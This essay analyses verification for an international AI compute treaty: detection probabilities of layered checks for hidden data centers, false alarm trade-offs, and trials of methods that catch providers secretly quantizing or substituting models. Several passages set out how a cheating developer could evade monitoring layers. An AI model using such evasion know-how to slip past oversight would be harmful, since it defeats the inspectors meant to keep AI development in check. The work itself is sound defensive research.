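Three layers that would each miss a hidden data center more often than not would together catch two out of three, which explains much of the appeal of layering. Each added layer helps less, because it can only catch what the others have missed. A fourth layer with a detection probability of 0.2 would raise the combined probability on Route C by 7 percentage points.

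### What independence assumes

If the layers are independent, a miss by the satellites doesn't change the probability that chip tracking will also miss. That is a strong assumption, because a site that satellites miss probably belongs to a careful developer, who has probably also been careful about where it bought its chips.

The exact rule instead multiplies conditional miss probabilities: the chance that satellites miss, the chance that chip tracking misses *given that satellites have*, and the chance that intelligence misses given that both have. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, use this form for inspections that follow one another in time, where each miss is conditional on no earlier alarm. It applies equally well to layers that run at the same time. If chip tracking's chance of a miss is 0.75 instead of 0.6 after satellites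 miss, and intelligence's is 0.9 instead of 0.8 after both miss, the joint miss probability is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.47, and the combined detection probability drops from 66 to 53 percent.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", meaning that each could do the whole job alone. Two such layers can still fail together. In their own example of partial overlap, chips could have a lock that blocks forbidden work, which would make a hidden data center useless. But the inspectorate would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters whose chips lack the lock, probably using satellite images and non-technical methods. If those methods fail, the lock fails too. Network taps and analog sensors could also fail together, since both are likely to need small trusted clusters to analyze their data. If they shared a cluster, a single break-in could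 disable both.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Even an inspectorate that knows nothing about how its layers depend on each other can put limits on the total. Imagine 100 equally likely ways to hide the data center, of which satellites would find 30, chip tracking 40 and intelligence 20. If everything that satellites and intelligence can find is also among the 40 that chip tracking finds, the three layers together find 40. If no two layers find the same site, they find 90. The total can never be less than the best layer finds alone or more than the sum, so

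largest pᵢ ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ (or 1, if the sum is greater).

The range is 40 to 90 percent for Route C, 50 to 90 percent for Route B, and 60 to 100 percent for Route A.

Whether such wide ranges matter depends on the developer. The developer that would gain 1 and lose 2 has a threshold of 1/3, and every value in the range for Route C is high enough. The developer that would gain four times as much has a threshold of 2/3. Even independent layers fall just short of that, at 66.4 percent, so the inspectorate would need layers that tend to catch what the others miss.

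The bounds also affect how the inspectorate should spend its money. At the lower bound, satellites and intelligence add nothing to chip tracking, so only spending on chip tracking helps. Raising its detection probability from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the lower bound by 10 percentage points but lifts the figure that assumes independence by less than 6. An inspectorate that is unsure its layers are independent should therefore put more into its best layer than the product rule suggests.

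### Layers that fail together

A simple model lies between the extremes. With probability c, something disables every layer at once, and otherwise the layers fail independently. Then

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)].

On Route C, the common cause might be a mole in the inspectorate who tells the developer where the satellites are pointed, which serial numbers the inspectors are tracing, and which of its employees are informants. With c = 0.1, the combined detection probability is 0.9 × 0.664, or 60 percent. With c = 0.3 it is 46 percent, and with c = 0.5 it is 33 percent, which is just too low to deter even the less tempted developer.

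This calculation treats 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 as the layers' detection probabilities when no common failure has disabled them. If the figures came from a record that already included common failures, each layer's detection probability must be slightly higher when there is no such failure, and the combined probability for c = 0.1 is 64 percent instead of 60.

On Route C, a 10 percent chance that a common cause defeats every layer (c = 0.1) lowers the detection probability by only a few percentage points, because the layers are weak anyway. It lowers detection far more in a strong regime. Ten independent layers with a detection probability of 0.5 each would miss about one violation in a thousand. With c = 0.1 they would miss about one in ten, and an eleventh layer would change almost nothing, since P can never exceed 1 − c. Past a certain point, the inspectorate gains more by looking for shared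 weaknesses, such as a common supplier or database, than by adding instruments.

### Why a cheater's misses coincide

Suppose that in any 60-day period each layer on Route C is either working or out of action, and that a working layer always finds the run. Satellites are out of action 70 percent of the time, chip tracking 60 percent and intelligence 80 percent, independently of each other. All three are therefore out in about 34 percent of periods. If someone forgot to declare a data center and wasn't trying to hide it, its run would start in a random period and go unnoticed about a third of the time.

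A developer that can see which layers are working waits for a period in which all three are out. This takes three periods on average, about half a year. Engineers who test each layer at random times would still find the same detection probability as before, but the combined detection probability against this developer is zero. If the developer can observe only chip tracking, perhaps through a contact at the registry, it waits until that layer is out and faces the other two, which catch it with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent. Keeping secret which instruments are working therefore helps a good deal, as does sending the repair crew at irregular times.

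Cheaters also look for single measures that defeat several layers. Keeping the staff small and closely watched weakens whistleblower programs, interviews and foreign intelligence. Splitting a hidden data center into many small ones makes each harder to see from space and lets the developer buy chips in smaller lots that attract less attention. Random faults don't tend to affect several layers together, so a record of them will make the layers look more independent than they are against a cheater.

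Evading one layer can also make detection by another more likely. A developer that builds underground to escape satellites needs tunnelling crews, which gives an intelligence service more people to recruit. The inspectorate can strengthen this effect by treating an attempt to disable one layer as evidence of a violation. The IAEA lists denial of access and signs of tampering with its equipment among possible anomalies, which are conditions that might result from diversion or that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Under such a rule, a developer that cuts a power sensor's cable to avoid one alarm sets off another. Honest operators also cut cables by mistake, so the rule produces some false alarms.

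### How many alarms should count

Layers sometimes raise false alarms about honest parties. A satellite analyst may mistake a cold-storage warehouse for a data center, or a clerk may mistype a serial number so that a chip seems to have vanished. Suppose each of the three layers on Route C independently raises a false alarm with probability 0.05 in a 60-day period.

If any alarm counts, an honest party escapes suspicion only when all three layers stay silent, so the false alarm probability is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. If the inspectorate acts only when at least two layers agree, it is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 percent. The stricter rule also loses violations. Two or more layers detect a hidden data center with probability

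(0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.212.

To judge how likely an alarm is to indicate a violation, the inspectorate also needs the prior probability of a violation. If the prior is 5 percent, 50 of every 1,000 periods contain a violation and 950 do not. If any alarm counts, the inspectorate gets 33 true alarms and 135 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is true is 33/168, about 20 percent. If two layers must agree, it gets about 11 true alarms and 7 false ones, and the probability rises to 61 percent.

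| Route C, all figures illustrative | Any alarm counts | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 66% | 21% |
| False alarm probability in 60 days | 14% | 0.7% |
| Chance that an honest party faces at least one alarm in a year | 60% | 4% |
| Chance that an alarm implies a violation | 20% | 61% |
| Chance of a violation when there is no alarm | 2% | 4% |

Neither rule would satisfy diplomats. Under the lenient rule, most honest parties would come under suspicion at some point in the year, and four in five alarms would be false. Under the strict rule, alarms are credible, but a violator has a nearly four in five chance of avoiding one, and the absence of an alarm barely lowers the probability of a violation from the prior of 5 percent. The reliability of an alarm also depends heavily on that prior. With a prior of 1 percent, the probability of a violation after an alarm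 is only 4 percent under the lenient rule and 23 percent under the strict one.

The 61 percent figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which is as doubtful as it was for misses, because one innocent cause can trigger several layers. A state might have a secret data center that is perfectly legal, say a military one too small for a forbidden run. Satellite images would show an unexplained building, some chips in the registry would be unaccounted for, and informants would report that something is being kept quiet. Suppose that such a site triggers all three layers in one out of every hundred periods in which the state complies. The false alarm probability of the two-of-three rule then rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percent, and the chance that an alarm reflects a real violation falls from 61 to 39 percent.

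### Weighing evidence instead of counting votes

Both rules give every alarm the same weight. A better method gives each result a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that result if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. On Route C, an alarm from chip tracking has a ratio of 0.4/0.05 = 8, and one from intelligence has a ratio of 0.2/0.05 = 4. When chip tracking raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.6/0.95 = 0.63, which is mild evidence against a violation.

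If the layers are independent, the inspectorate multiplies the prior odds by each layer's ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 19, the probability of a violation is 9 percent given an alarm from intelligence alone and 21 percent given one from chip tracking alone. It is 68 percent if satellites and chip tracking raise an alarm but intelligence does not, and 91 percent if all three do. If the layers are not independent, the inspectorate has to use the probability of the whole pattern of results instead of multiplying the ratios.

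On Route A, counting votes can lead to bad decisions. Suppose chip attestation has a false alarm probability of 0.001, while re-running samples and interviewing staff each have one of 0.05. If only attestation raises an alarm, the probability of a violation is 92 percent. If only the other two raise alarms, it is 56 percent. A two-of-three rule would trigger a response only in the second case, even though a violation is more likely in the first.

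The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that among all tests with a given false alarm probability, the one that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value has the highest detection probability. The gain is largest when the inspectorate keeps the original readings, because a record of alarms alone treats a reading just below the threshold the same as one far below it. Suppose each layer on Route C produces a reading with normally distributed error, and a violation shifts the reading enough to give the detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 at a false alarm probability of 0.05. The table compares the best weighted sum of the three readings with rules that count alarms.

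| Overall false alarm probability | Counting alarms | Weighing the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 66% detected (any alarm) | 81% detected |
| 5% | 41% detected (any alarm, with stricter thresholds) | 62% detected |
| 0.7% | 21% detected (two of three) | 31% detected |

Power sensors produce readings of this kind, but informants do not, so the improvement on a real Route C would probably be smaller. Someone would have to judge how much more likely a given rumor is if there is a hidden data center than if there isn't.

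Material accountancy in nuclear safeguards is an example of pooling checks that are known to be dependent. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so if inspectors overestimate it by 2 kilograms, material will seem to have appeared in the earlier period and disappeared in the later one. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, study an inspector facing an operator who may spread a diversion over several periods. When the timing of detection does not matter, the inspector's best test adds up the apparent gains and losses from all the periods and compares only the total with a threshold. The errors in the intermediate inventories cancel when the periods are added together.

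Suppose inspectors measure each inventory over two periods with a standard error of 2 kilograms, measure the flows in between exactly, and accept an overall false alarm probability of 5 percent. If an operator diverts 8 kilograms of plutonium, half in each period, separate tests of the two balances detect this with probability 56 percent, but a test of their sum detects it with probability 88 percent. If the operator diverts all 8 kilograms in one period, the probability for separate tests rises to about 82 percent, while the probability for the sum stays at 88 percent, as it does for any other split.

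For AI layers, this would mean that two instruments that share a source of error can be *more* useful together, provided the inspectorate models the shared error and combines the readings to remove it. The inspectorate loses this advantage if it counts their alarms separately.

### Choosing the false alarm probability

A likelihood ratio still needs a threshold, which determines the false alarm probability α. Researchers in medicine and biology choose α by convention, and Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors do the same, usually choosing 0.01 or 0.05. They think convention is inadequate for safeguards because a false accusation can seriously harm both sides. They instead include the harm from false alarms in the game's payoffs.

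The simplest version comes from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. If it complies, it still loses f whenever there is a false alarm. On average compliance costs it fα, and a violation brings it d(1 − p) − bp. It prefers to comply if

p > (d + fα)/(b + d).

Without false alarms, this is the familiar threshold, which is 1/3 when d = 1 and b = 2. False alarms raise it, because a state that expects accusations even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by 0.5, the rule that any alarm counts raises the threshold from 33 to 36 percent, still well below the rule's detection probability of 66 percent. The two-of-three rule produces fewer false alarms and barely changes the threshold, but its detection probability of 21 percent is below the threshold,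 so the state has an incentive to cheat.

False alarms also cost the inspectorate something, say e for each one. If it can announce α in advance and is bound by it, the best choice is the smallest α that still makes compliance worthwhile, since any larger value only adds false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada give the equation for it,

fα + (b + d)β(α) = b,

where β(α) is the miss probability of the best test at that α. They show that the same equation holds for a whole series of checks if α and β stand for the overall probabilities, as long as the payoffs do not depend on when the alarm comes. Parties to an AI agreement could therefore negotiate one overall false alarm probability and leave technicians to divide it among the layers.

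If a violation shifts a single test's reading by 1.5 standard errors, as in an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, the solution is a false-alarm probability α of 2.8 percent for the developer that would gain 1, lose 2 if caught and lose 0.5 from a false alarm. For the developer that would gain 4, α is 15 percent.

| α | Detection probability | Deters the developer that gains 1? | Deters the developer that gains 4? |
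|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (convention) | 20% | No | No |
| 2.8% | 34% | Just | No |
| 5% (convention) | 44% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 68% | Yes | Just |

Neither of the conventional false-alarm rates, 1 percent and 5 percent, works well. A rate of 1 percent deters nobody. At 5 percent, the inspectorate accuses honest developers nearly twice as often as necessary in the first case and still fails to deter cheating in the second. At the exact solution, a developer is indifferent between complying and cheating, so a prudent inspectorate would set the rate slightly higher.

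Accepting more false alarms does not always increase compliance. Avenhaus and Krieger examine a game in which the violator's gain grows with the time until detection. If the gain is moderate, the operator complies whenever the false alarm probability α is above some value. If the gain is larger, the operator complies only when α lies between two values, because above the upper one the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of the extra detection. If the gain is larger still, no value of α deters violation.

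Avenhaus and Zamir find that if the inspectorate cannot commit itself in advance, the operator does not always comply in equilibrium, as in the two-by-two game. Their analysis also separates the technical question from the political one. For any given α, the best test depends only on the statistics of measurement and the ways material could be diverted. Gains, penalties and the harm of false accusations matter only in a second game, which determines α. This separation would suit an AI agreement, since engineers could design the test before the governments had agreed about anything else.

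Even so, Avenhaus and Krieger write that nobody has yet used game theory to choose α in practice, because the required payoffs are hard to estimate. The calculation is probably more useful in reverse. Negotiators who settle on an α of 5 percent can work out how large a temptation it would deter and ask whether any party is likely to be more tempted than that.

### From an alarm to an inspection

An alarm can trigger a more expensive check instead of an accusation, which lets the inspectorate use a sensitive rule first and a precise one afterwards. Suppose that on Route C any alarm triggers an on-site inspection, which finds an existing hidden data center with probability 0.9 and wrongly accuses an honest state with probability 0.01. The combined detection probability is 0.664 × 0.9, or 60 percent, and an honest state faces a false accusation with probability 0.143 × 0.01, or 0.14 percent,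 in each 60-day period. An accusation is then correct 96 percent of the time. The two-step procedure does better than the two-of-three rule on all three measures, but it requires about 17 inspections in every 100 periods, of which three or four are at sites with a hidden data center.

This calculation assumes that inspectors know where to go. A satellite image gives them a location, but a shortage in the chip registry shows only that the chips are not where they were registered. After an alarm like that, inspectors would have to search for the chips, which costs more than inspecting a known site and is less likely to succeed.

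Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings. The inspectorate would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those used in arms control treaties. It could then concentrate on the suspicious site and sample more of its chips, records and staff. After that it could demand more intrusive access. A compliance test that normally reveals only "yes" or "no" might release more information, and selected people, starting with the developer's own employees, might examine the declarations directly. In an emergency, the inspectorate could ask the party to switch off its data centers during the investigation. They also propose partial penalties, so that a party can't build up a large violation from a series of small ambiguous ones.

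The IAEA already works roughly like this. When records don't match each other or what inspectors observe, it calls this a discrepancy and looks for an innocent explanation. If it finds none, it may conclude that nuclear material is unaccountably missing. It treats a significant difference in the material balance as a possible anomaly from the start. Baker and colleagues report that the agency commonly responds to ambiguous findings by having a facility's inventory established again, which is slow and costly. The cost gives operators a reason to keep accurate books.

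The weakness of escalation is that it is slow. After each inspection the IAEA sends the state a statement of the results, usually within 60 days, and even that statement is preliminary. A forbidden run on 500 chips takes 58 days in the illustrative regime, so an AI inspectorate that took as long as the IAEA might not report its results until the run had finished. A temporary shutdown would give inspectors more time on Routes A and B, where the run uses declared chips, but it would not help on Route C, where the data center is undiscovered.

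### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Some treaties let one party demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another's territory. These *challenge inspections* can serve as the last step after an alarm only if a state is willing to request one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Their short article for Uppsala University draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but it gives no count of the inspections that states declined to request, so it is unclear how often this happens.

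If states follow up only half of the alarms on Route C, the two-step procedure's detection probability falls from 60 percent to 30 percent, and the developer with a threshold of 1/3 again has a reason to cheat. Better sensors would not help much, because a patron that discourages accusations does so whichever layer raised the alarm. Its protection therefore acts like a common cause with a very large c.

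Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose taking the decision to inspect away from governments. A permanent network would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly in the use of computing power would automatically trigger an on-site inspection. They also favor inspectors from a neutral institution, whose findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. National intelligence is easier to dismiss because third parties cannot easily verify it, so an alarm that convinces one government may not convince others.

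The choice of α matters much more when alarms trigger inspections automatically. Governments deciding case by case can quietly drop an alarm that seems implausible, but an automatic rule sends inspectors every time. With the figures for Route C, a rule that any single alarm is enough would send inspectors to each honest party almost once a year. The two-of-three rule would do so about once in 23 years, but it would catch only a fifth of the hidden data centers. Parties might accept something in between if inspectors also made routine visits to large sites, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest, because an inspection would then no longer imply that anyone had accused the host.

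## Estimating detection probabilities that sampling cannot supply

The combined figures for the invented regime, such as 66 percent on Route C, depend on eight assumed detection probabilities. A real inspectorate could calculate some of these from a sampling plan, as with the 46 chips out of 10,000, and measure others by staging violations and counting how many an instrument detects. It would have to rely on expert judgment for the rest.

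Estimating the detection probability of most layers takes a mixture of calculation, trials and expert judgment. When inspectors re-run samples of declared work, they can calculate the chance that a false record lands in the sample. Only a trial can show how often re-running a false record reveals the falsification, and experts have to judge whether a state with a large budget could forge a record that passes.

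| Layer | What an inspectorate can calculate or measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples of declared work | Share of records sampled; error rates of the comparison | Whether the developer can forge records that pass |
| Chip attestation | Results of attempts to break the chips | Whether a state has a secret way in |
| Power sensors, network taps | Instrument error; error in predicting a job's power use or traffic | Whether one job can be made to look like another |
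| Chip tracking | Mismatches between the registry and the chips on site | How many chips never entered the registry |
| Satellite imagery | Share of known data centers that analysts recognize | How well a hidden site would blend in |
| Staff interviews, national intelligence | Very little | Nearly everything |

### Trials of methods that recheck declared work

Most published trials of such methods address a commercial problem, in which a customer pays for a large language model and suspects that the provider is running a smaller or cruder one. One common method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. This kind of cheating would matter to an arms control inspectorate because it frees chips. In tests reported in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider that skipped every other layer of the model reduced its computation by 38 percent.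 At the illustrative data center, that would free 3,800 of the 10,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in about eight days while the records showed every chip busy with customers' requests.

Rechecking is easiest when an honest computation always gives exactly the same output. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this for quantized models that people download. If honest conversions of the same original always match, anyone can repeat the conversion, compare hashes and detect any deviation without false alarms. But the publisher must fix several details in advance, including how the software combines multiplications with additions. The publisher must also supply the exact auxiliary file that guided the conversion, because an independent party could not recompute that file on the processors tested.

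Large models in everyday use are harder to check because numerical noise often makes two honest runs differ slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the provider and a trusted reference copy the same random seed. This removes the randomness in choosing words, though not the numerical noise, so the provider has little room to depart from the reference copy's predictions. The paper reports that the method detects 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens (words or parts of words) with an AUC above 0.999. A second version, which also compares the model's internal activity, needs only two tokens.

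The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. It averages over all alarm thresholds, but an inspectorate has to pick one. With an AUC of 0.999, the detection probability is at least 90 percent if the inspectorate accepts a false alarm probability of 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, the detection probability could be as low as zero, because all the test's mistakes could lie in that narrow range. If the suspicion scores of honest and dishonest outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, it is still about 90 percent. An inspectorate that runs 3,000 checks would care about this range, because it would get 30 false alarms at the 1 percent setting and only three at the 0.1 percent setting. It can also check longer outputs, which should separate honest from dishonest runs further.

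*IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to measure the two numbers an inspectorate needs for each request, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. It tests replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an 8-billion-parameter one, replacing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 14-billion-parameter one, and using 8-bit quantization. It does not test model substitution on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, because the larger ones cost too much to run.

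The researchers chose the cheats in these trials, and the results depend heavily on that choice. *FlashProve-Next* measures the share of the computation that fails a check, weighting each part by the compute it requires. Its test used only a model of 0.6 billion parameters, six prompts and 48 tokens, but it included two versions of the same cheat.

| Cheat | Computation saved | Share that fails when each matrix multiplication is checked separately | Share that fails when only the boundaries between layers are checked |
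|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting another model | 21% | 82% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights only | not stated | 68% | 3.3% |
| Skipping every other layer, naive version | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| Skipping every other layer, "zero chain" version | 38% | 0.011% | 38% |

If each check draws a piece of the computation at random, weighted by how much computation it takes, nine checks of separate multiplications would catch the naive version with 90 percent probability. Catching the zero-chain version with the same probability would take about 21,000 checks, even though it saves the provider no more computation. Checking at the layer boundaries solves that problem but barely detects the 8-bit weights. A stricter variant of the first check flags at least 97 percent of the computation for every cheat tested, but the researchers list several cheats they did not measure, and a developer looking for a way to cheat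 would start with those.

Some papers derive their detection rates instead. *VeriLLM* (2025) argues that a provider running an 8-bit version of the model has a negligible chance of passing, given enough samples and thresholds set by calibration. The proof depends on the accuracy of that calibration, which has to be done on real hardware. Fingerprinting, which tries to identify a model from its outputs alone, has a similar weakness. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for signs of substitution in the probabilities a model gives to unlikely words, and its references include a study of how providers could spoof fingerprints.

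None of these results gives a detection probability for Route A, where the developer misreports a *training* run. Re-running training still needs tests that catch forgeries, and Baker and colleagues also list predicting how much power a given job should draw as an open challenge. Until engineers can predict this, a trial of power sensors would measure how accurately they read power, but not how well they detect misreporting. The illustrative 0.5 for each of these layers therefore remains a guess, even though other parts of the same technology have been carefully tested.

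### How visible a hidden data center is

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) offers the closest thing to a published estimate for Route C. It assesses each detection method at different site sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, to find where the method stops working. At 10,000 chips, a data center draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 chips, it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 chips, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

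Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence on satellite detection comes from a single open-source program by Joshua Clymer that classifies images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are consistent with a true detection probability anywhere from zero to about 53 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range), so the sharp break at 10 megawatts is partly due to the small sample, though it fits what engineers know about cooling. A more serious limitation is that the owners of these data centers were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, and they say that researchers have hardly investigated active concealment.

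The invented regime's chips are about as fast as an H100, so the forbidden run needs a site of around 500 chips, drawing roughly half a megawatt. At that size, the illustrative detection probability of 0.3 for satellites is probably too high. With a higher threshold, a forbidden run would need a larger site, which is easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list four treaty proposals with strict limits on training, one at 10²⁴ operations like the invented regime, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A run at the highest limit would need about 480,000 chips to finish in 60 days, and a site drawing nearly 500 megawatts is very hard to hide from a satellite. An expert's probability for "a hidden data center" is therefore of little use unless the expert also states the site's size.

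Chip records look more promising, but they leave enough chips untraced for many violations. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and located the data centers that house 15 percent of the total. Neither figure is a detection probability, because Epoch was cataloging large sites, mostly belonging to companies with no reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that when a search of published satellite images fails, its staff look for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address. The operator of a secret site would not file an honest permit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 2,000 sites of 500 chips each.

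Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a proposed agreement between the United States and China called Plan A, give a more optimistic figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI-relevant computing power in large data centers that states could declare. The other 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, but Plan A relies instead on the argument that a covert project with so few chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That may well be right if the treaty is meant to preserve a balance, but it doesn't help if a single run at the threshold is dangerous.

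Power records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. A 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night stands out, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. A 100-kilowatt load is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation may be possible even for a large site.

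Where nobody has run a trial, physics and logistics can narrow a judgment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Heat sensors would probably not detect the site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Satellites have a better chance during construction, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose hulls take skills similar to those needed for the data center's capsules, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Maintenance is also a severe obstacle. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

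This judgment is well supported for a very large site, but much of it does not apply to a small one. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, while the illustrative 500-chip run would have about 14 in 58 days. A few spare servers might be enough to handle the smaller run's interruptions.

The estimates for staff and intelligence depend almost entirely on how many people know about the project and how loyal they remain. Suppose each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in time. The chance that at least one does is 78 percent with 300 people and under 10 percent with 20. If careful vetting lowers the individual chance to 0.1 percent, the chance with 300 people falls to 26 percent. No one has data that would distinguish 0.5 percent from 0.1 percent, so an expert's single number for national intelligence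 is mostly a guess about loyalty.

### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most of it at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. They found the material where it should have been. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment program. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover, and some at sites the agency had never visited.

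The routine inspections had worked reasonably well for checking whether Iraq was diverting declared material. Their detection probability for an undeclared enrichment plant was close to zero, because nobody sent the inspectors to look for one. Much of Iraq's program used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so experts asked in 1989 to estimate the chance of detecting an Iraqi enrichment plant would probably have pictured a different kind of plant.

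A clean inspection record can lower the probability of a violation, but it also changes where any remaining violation is likely to be. Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 5 percent, divided equally between declared and hidden sites, and inspections catch 90 percent of violations at declared sites and none at hidden sites. After a clean report, the probability of a violation falls to 2.8 percent, but the chance that any violation is at a hidden site rises from 50 to 91 percent. An AI inspectorate with excellent results from re-running declared work would be in the same position. It should report a separate detection probability for each route and never average them, because an average could hide a poor figure for Route C behind good ones for Routes A and B.

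### Why a verification score is not a detection probability

An inspectorate short of data might hope to borrow numbers from older treaties. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, what the treaty says about national technical means (a state's own satellites and other sensors), and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

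START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scores highest of the treaties they name, at 58.69. The Treaty on Open Skies, which allows observation flights, scores 36.47, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. The exceptions, they argue, depend more on the politics of the negotiations than on the danger of the weapons.

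The score of 58.69 measures what negotiators wrote down. It does not refer to a violation of a particular size or to a deadline, so it is not the probability of any event. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and users of their online tool can change the ranking by changing the weights, but the chance of finding a hidden missile does not depend on such choices.

Adding up mechanisms also hides gaps. If the invented regime gained a fourth layer on Route A, its mechanism count would rise, but its chance of finding a hidden data center would not change. Wan and colleagues give the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to national technical means. On Route C, however, inspectors cannot access a site until someone has found it, and much of that detection relies on national satellites and intelligence. The score is more useful as a record of what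 states have been willing to accept, which can help AI negotiators judge which layers are politically realistic.

### Working with uncertain inputs

An inspectorate can make decisions with poor estimates if it is open about how poor they are. It should start by replacing each figure with a range that a skeptical outsider would accept. The table does this for Route C, using invented ranges and assuming for simplicity that the layers are independent. The original values for the three layers are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and each of the first three rows varies one of them while holding the other two fixed.

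| Layer varied | Range assumed (illustrative) | Combined detection probability on Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite imagery | 0 to 0.3 | 52% to 66% |
| Chip tracking | 0.1 to 0.7 | 50% to 83% |
| National intelligence | 0.05 to 0.5 | 60% to 79% |
| All three at once | as above | 15% to 90% |

When an estimate ranges from 15 to 90 percent, each side of a debate can quote the end it prefers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes this happening in the debate over nuclear test bans. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions that made this easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it was and the consequences of being caught. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismic data.

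*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. This makes a favorable conclusion more convincing, because it holds even under bad conditions. An unfavorable conclusion is less informative, because the pessimistic assumptions may be very unlikely to all hold at once. The 15 percent in the table, for example, requires all three layers to be at their worst.

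Asking which input could change the decision is usually more productive. For the developer that cheats when detection is below 1/3, varying any one layer within its range leaves the combined probability above the threshold. But satellites will probably miss a half-megawatt site, so suppose they contribute nothing. If intelligence still detects the violation 20 percent of the time, chip tracking must detect it at least 17 percent of the time to deter this developer. If intelligence detects it only 5 percent of the time, chip tracking must reach 30 percent. Deterring the more tempted developer, whose threshold is 2/3, takes 58 percent from chip tracking even with intelligence at 20 percent. The inspectorate can therefore leave the satellite estimate alone and spend its research budget on finding out whether chip tracking's detection rate is nearer to 10 percent or 60.

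A verifier can estimate these probabilities by running blind trials. With the owner's secret consent, a team diverts some chips without reporting it and tries to assemble them somewhere without being noticed. The analysts who watch the registry do not know when a trial is under way, because they would look harder if they did. Some periods contain no staged violation, so the trials also measure the false alarm rate. The team should know how the registry works and be paid for evading it, because otherwise the trial measures how well the system catches careless people.

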